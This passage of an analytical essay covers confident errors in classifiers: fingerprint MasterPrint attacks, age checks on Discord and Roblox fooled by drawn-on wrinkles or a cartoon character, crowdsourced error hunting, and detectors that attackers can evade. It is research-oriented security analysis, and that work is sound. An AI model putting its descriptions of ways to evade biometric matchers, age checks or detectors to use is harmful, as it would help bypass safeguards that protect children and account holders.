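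A system's false match rate is the chance that it accepts two prints from different people as the same. The table gives the share of test subjects whom the artificial print matched at three settings, in per cent. VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, guided the search, and the other two matchers played no part in it:

| Matcher | False match rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger | 1.1 | 22.5 | 76.7 |
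| Bozorth3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Innovatrics | 0.8 | 3.6 | 25.3 |

Bontrager and colleagues consider a false match rate of 0.1% realistic and 1% unlikely. This rate applies to one pair of partial prints, and the dataset holds 12 partial prints for each person, so at 0.1% an ordinary print could match up to 1.2% of people. The artificial print's success rate of 22.5% against VeriFinger is therefore at least 19 times that of an ordinary print. Comparing 22.5% directly with 0.1% would overstate the advantage as 225 times. Against the other matchers, the artificial print is at least two to three times as effective as an ordinary one. For Bozorth3, the researchers put the advantage at around 30 times, apparently because they compared with the rate for a single pair.

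An attacker would want this error because the system acts directly on the score, and a match unlocks the phone. The difficult step is getting the print into the system. Bontrager and colleagues tested image files, but an attacker would have to make a false finger that reproduces the ridges well enough for the sensor. They say the images could in principle be transferred to such an object, but they did not make one.

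An attacker can also match more people by trying several prints. An earlier set of five artificial prints, which were lists of ridge features without images, matched 30.7% of people at the 0.1% setting when the attacker could try all five. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) evolves several images so that later ones cover people whom a single print misses. A phone that locks after a few failed attempts limits this strategy.

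The matchers also differ from the classifiers discussed so far. When the researchers submitted random noise, the matchers detected no ridge endings or forks to compare. A fingerprint system may therefore resist noise and still accept a well-chosen artificial print, because the print has those features.

### Age checks that accepted the wrong face

The clearest recent failures in deployed systems come from services that estimate a user's age from a picture of their face. In July 2025, when the UK's Online Safety Act began to require robust age checks for adult content, journalists tested the chat service Discord's check. PC Gamer reported in *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* that the check accepted a video-game character as an adult, despite a step meant to confirm that a live person was present.

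In January 2026 the gaming platform Roblox made age checks compulsory for chat. Within a week, according to Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck*, the system had placed a boy with drawn-on wrinkles and stubble in the group for people aged 21 and over, and had classified someone as an adult from a photograph of the singer Kurt Cobain. Roblox's chief safety officer replied that nobody should expect the system to be flawless overnight and that tens of millions of users had completed the check. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Roblox says that independent laboratories have tested and certified its supplier's technology, though certification evidently did not rule out these failures.

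All four premises hold in the Roblox cases. The users controlled what the camera saw, the error got through the check, the platform assigned a chat group from the age estimate, and a child who wanted to talk to adults could do so. The Discord test also gave the journalists access to restricted content, although as adults they were already entitled to it.

It is less clear what these cases imply about confident regions, because none of the reports gives the systems' confidence. The errors may have been borderline estimates near an age limit. That is less likely for the boy, whose estimate was well above 18, but a system can estimate an age of 21 and still be very uncertain. Nobody had to optimise an image. Pencil lines and a picture of an older face are natural things to try, and they work because they contain real signs of age. They are more like the fingerprint with the right ridges than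 like static.

Most children who get past age checks don't need the network to make an error. The British charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and found that 46% of the children considered the checks easy to bypass and 32% had done so. Gioino (2026), in *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online*, reports that the most common methods in the survey were entering a false date of birth (13%), using someone else's login (9%) and using someone else's device (8%). One mother had caught her son drawing on a moustache, after which the system estimated his age as 15.

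The moustache received most of the attention, but the Age Verification Providers Association, in its *Response to Internet Matters report*, points out that such stories came only from the focus groups, so there is no survey estimate of how common they are. The association, which represents the suppliers of these systems, blames poor installations and says that credible checks for a live person would stop a drawn moustache or a cartoon character. This answer is reasonable for the cartoon character but weaker for the moustache, because the child wearing it is a live person in front of the camera, and the system would also need to recognise the drawing. Ofcom, in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, tells services that already have age checks to make them highly effective without further delay.

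There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of someone profiting from an image optimised to reach a confident region of a deployed classifier. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them. The survey suggests a simpler explanation, that optimising an image takes more skill than giving a false birthday, which takes a few seconds.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, comes closer to a realistic attack. The researchers altered images in ways people would not notice, which made models that answer questions about pictures respond confidently about the wrong content. People already use such models to check facts, compare products and moderate posts, so an attacker could benefit from their trust. But this is also a demonstration, and its adversarial examples are close to real pictures, so the attack does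 not need a large region of nonsense inputs that the model classifies confidently.

### Confident errors without an attacker

A confident error can do harm even if nobody seeks it out. Roblox's age check estimated that one 23-year-old was 16 or 17 and placed an 18-year-old in the group for ages 13 to 15, though neither person was trying to cause an error. Similarly, ResNet-50 confidently labels an ordinary photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion.

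Confident errors are known as unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are the cases a model is uncertain about, which people can check. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, from Google Research, describes the usual arrangement, in which a person looks at a photograph if the system is unsure whether it shows a cat, but not if the system is sure. Confident errors therefore miss the check that would correct them.

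In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied models that flag web pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. Random checks would find few of the serious errors. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. Among 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the model misses one of them, while it wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. Someone would have to read all 20,000 pages to be reasonably likely to find the one serious error.

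The researchers instead paid people online to find pages that the model got wrong. Their first design worked poorly because participants had to wait for other people to judge each page. Once participants could see the model's answer immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then put the two kinds of error in separate tasks and based payment on the model's confidence. A page that the model wrongly called harmless with nearly 100% confidence earned the maximum of 50 cents, and less confident errors earned proportionally less.

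For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of a sample the researchers drew evenly across all confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors participants found were pages the model had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. These pages made up roughly 6% or 7% of all submissions.

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail, because participants could see the model's answer before they submitted a page and could discard pages it handled correctly. The amount of searching behind each error is therefore unknown. But people without special training found many confident errors using only a web browser, for a small reward. The payment gave them a reason to find errors that might otherwise have benefited no one, and someone who wanted to place hateful pages beside advertisements could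 search in the same way.

The errors also had something in common. A new model trained only on cases that participants had found could classify other such cases fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the cases were unrelated. Models trained on the paid participants' errors did poorly on the errors from the sample, and vice versa, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses.

### Searching the data for hidden groups

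In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of this search. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in training, so the classifier may label a white dog a cat with high confidence. If it mislabels one white dog this way, it probably mislabels others.

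Their method collects all test items that the model assigns to a chosen class, such as "cat", with confidence above 0.65. It divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. Then it repeatedly picks a group, takes a random item from it and asks a person for the correct label. Each label has the value

u = 1 − γ × cost if the model was wrong, and u = −γ × cost if it was right,

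where γ sets how much the cost of asking matters. With γ = 0.2 and a cost of 1, finding an error is worth 0.8 and a wasted question costs 0.2.

To choose the next group, the method adds each group's average value so far to a bonus that is larger for groups it has queried less. Suppose it has queried ten items from group A, of which four were errors, and two from group B, neither of which was. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2. The standard bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of queries and n is the number for that group. This gives 0.70 for A and 1.58 for B. The sums are about 0.9 and 1.4, so the next query goes to B, even though A has the higher average. As a group runs out of items, earlier results from it count for less.

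Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, product reviews, factual and opinionated sentences, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. A person labelled up to 20% of the confident items. The researchers measured entropy to see whether the errors were concentrated in a few groups. Entropy is 3 bits if errors are spread evenly over eight groups and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four. The researchers' grouping had 32% to 37% lower entropy than a random one, which is roughly the drop from eight groups to four.

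The method for choosing groups did best on three of the four datasets and slightly worse than a rival method on product reviews. On the cats and dogs dataset, the full procedure also did better than querying random items, the items with the lowest model confidence, or those least similar to the training data. It often queried white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom white cats, which the model had learned to classify correctly.

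Finding these confident errors was easier than usual because, in three of the datasets, the researchers had created the gaps by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. The fourth dataset is more realistic, with training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews. The confidence threshold of 0.65 also includes many errors that a threshold of 0.99 would exclude. The method can only search data that someone has collected, so it could find a breed of dog missing from the training data, but not static or an image made to deceive CLIP.

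### A detector for unfamiliar inputs

The main reply to worries about large confident regions is that a classifier need not recognise nonsense itself, because a separate detector can reject unfamiliar inputs before the system acts on them. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Science of Rejection*, go further and argue that learning to reject a model's predictions is central to machine learning, with a leading role for human judgement. With a detector that gives each input a strangeness score d(x), the system accepts class k only if

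p_k(x) ≥ τ and d(x) ≤ t.

A confident error now has to lie in the overlap of two regions, which may be far smaller than the confident region alone.

This works fairly well on ordinary unfamiliar inputs, and an extra class kept most of them out in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. But a threshold like theirs also rejects 5% of genuine images. Roblox says it has over 150 million daily users. If each took its age check once with a genuine image and 5% were rejected, 7.5 million people would have to try again or prove their age another way, so an operator has a good reason to set the threshold lower than a security expert would like.

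Detectors can also recognise images from a known attack. Freiberger and colleagues trained one on 60,000 pictures, half of them photographs they had altered to match 25 captions at once. It correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 new pictures from the same procedure. Half of the test pictures were altered, but a real collection might contain only one altered picture in a million. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal pictures, someone would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the altered one. The researchers do not report testing the detector on pictures made to evade it.

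Detectors face a much harder test when an attacker knows about them, because the attacker can search for inputs that the classifier labels confidently and the detector accepts. Borji evaded a detector based on internal features in this way, and the certified detectors of Meinke and colleagues give no useful guarantee at a practical threshold.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) reports that current detectors of AI-generated images are vulnerable to adversarial examples under real-world conditions, which suggests that ordinary processing will not reliably remove the problem. The result doesn't transfer directly to detectors of unfamiliar content, because these detectors look for traces of artificial origin instead. But they are also neural classifiers, and adding one to a system adds its confident errors.

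A detector is still useful because it stops nonsense inputs that arise by accident and makes an attacker satisfy another condition, often without access to the detector's score. In Freiberger and colleagues' attack on search results, even a modest increase in effort might make buying an advertisement more attractive than the attack.

### What a confident region establishes

A confident region alone establishes none of the four premises. It contains inputs with high scores, and a reference label can show that some of those scores are wrong. Whether someone can submit one of these inputs depends on how the system receives them. If a service accepts any image file, searches like those of Nguyen and colleagues are enough to establish the first premise, at least if the attacker can query the network or has a copy of it.

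The shape of the region affects whether the error survives processing. An input far from the region's edge can undergo more compression, cropping or camera noise before its classification changes than one just inside it. A smoothing certificate can prove part of this for small changes, but the rest has to be tested on the actual system. Whether the system acts on the score, and whether anyone would profit if it did, depends on the system's design and on what people want from it, so the same network might give people a reason to attack one service but not another.
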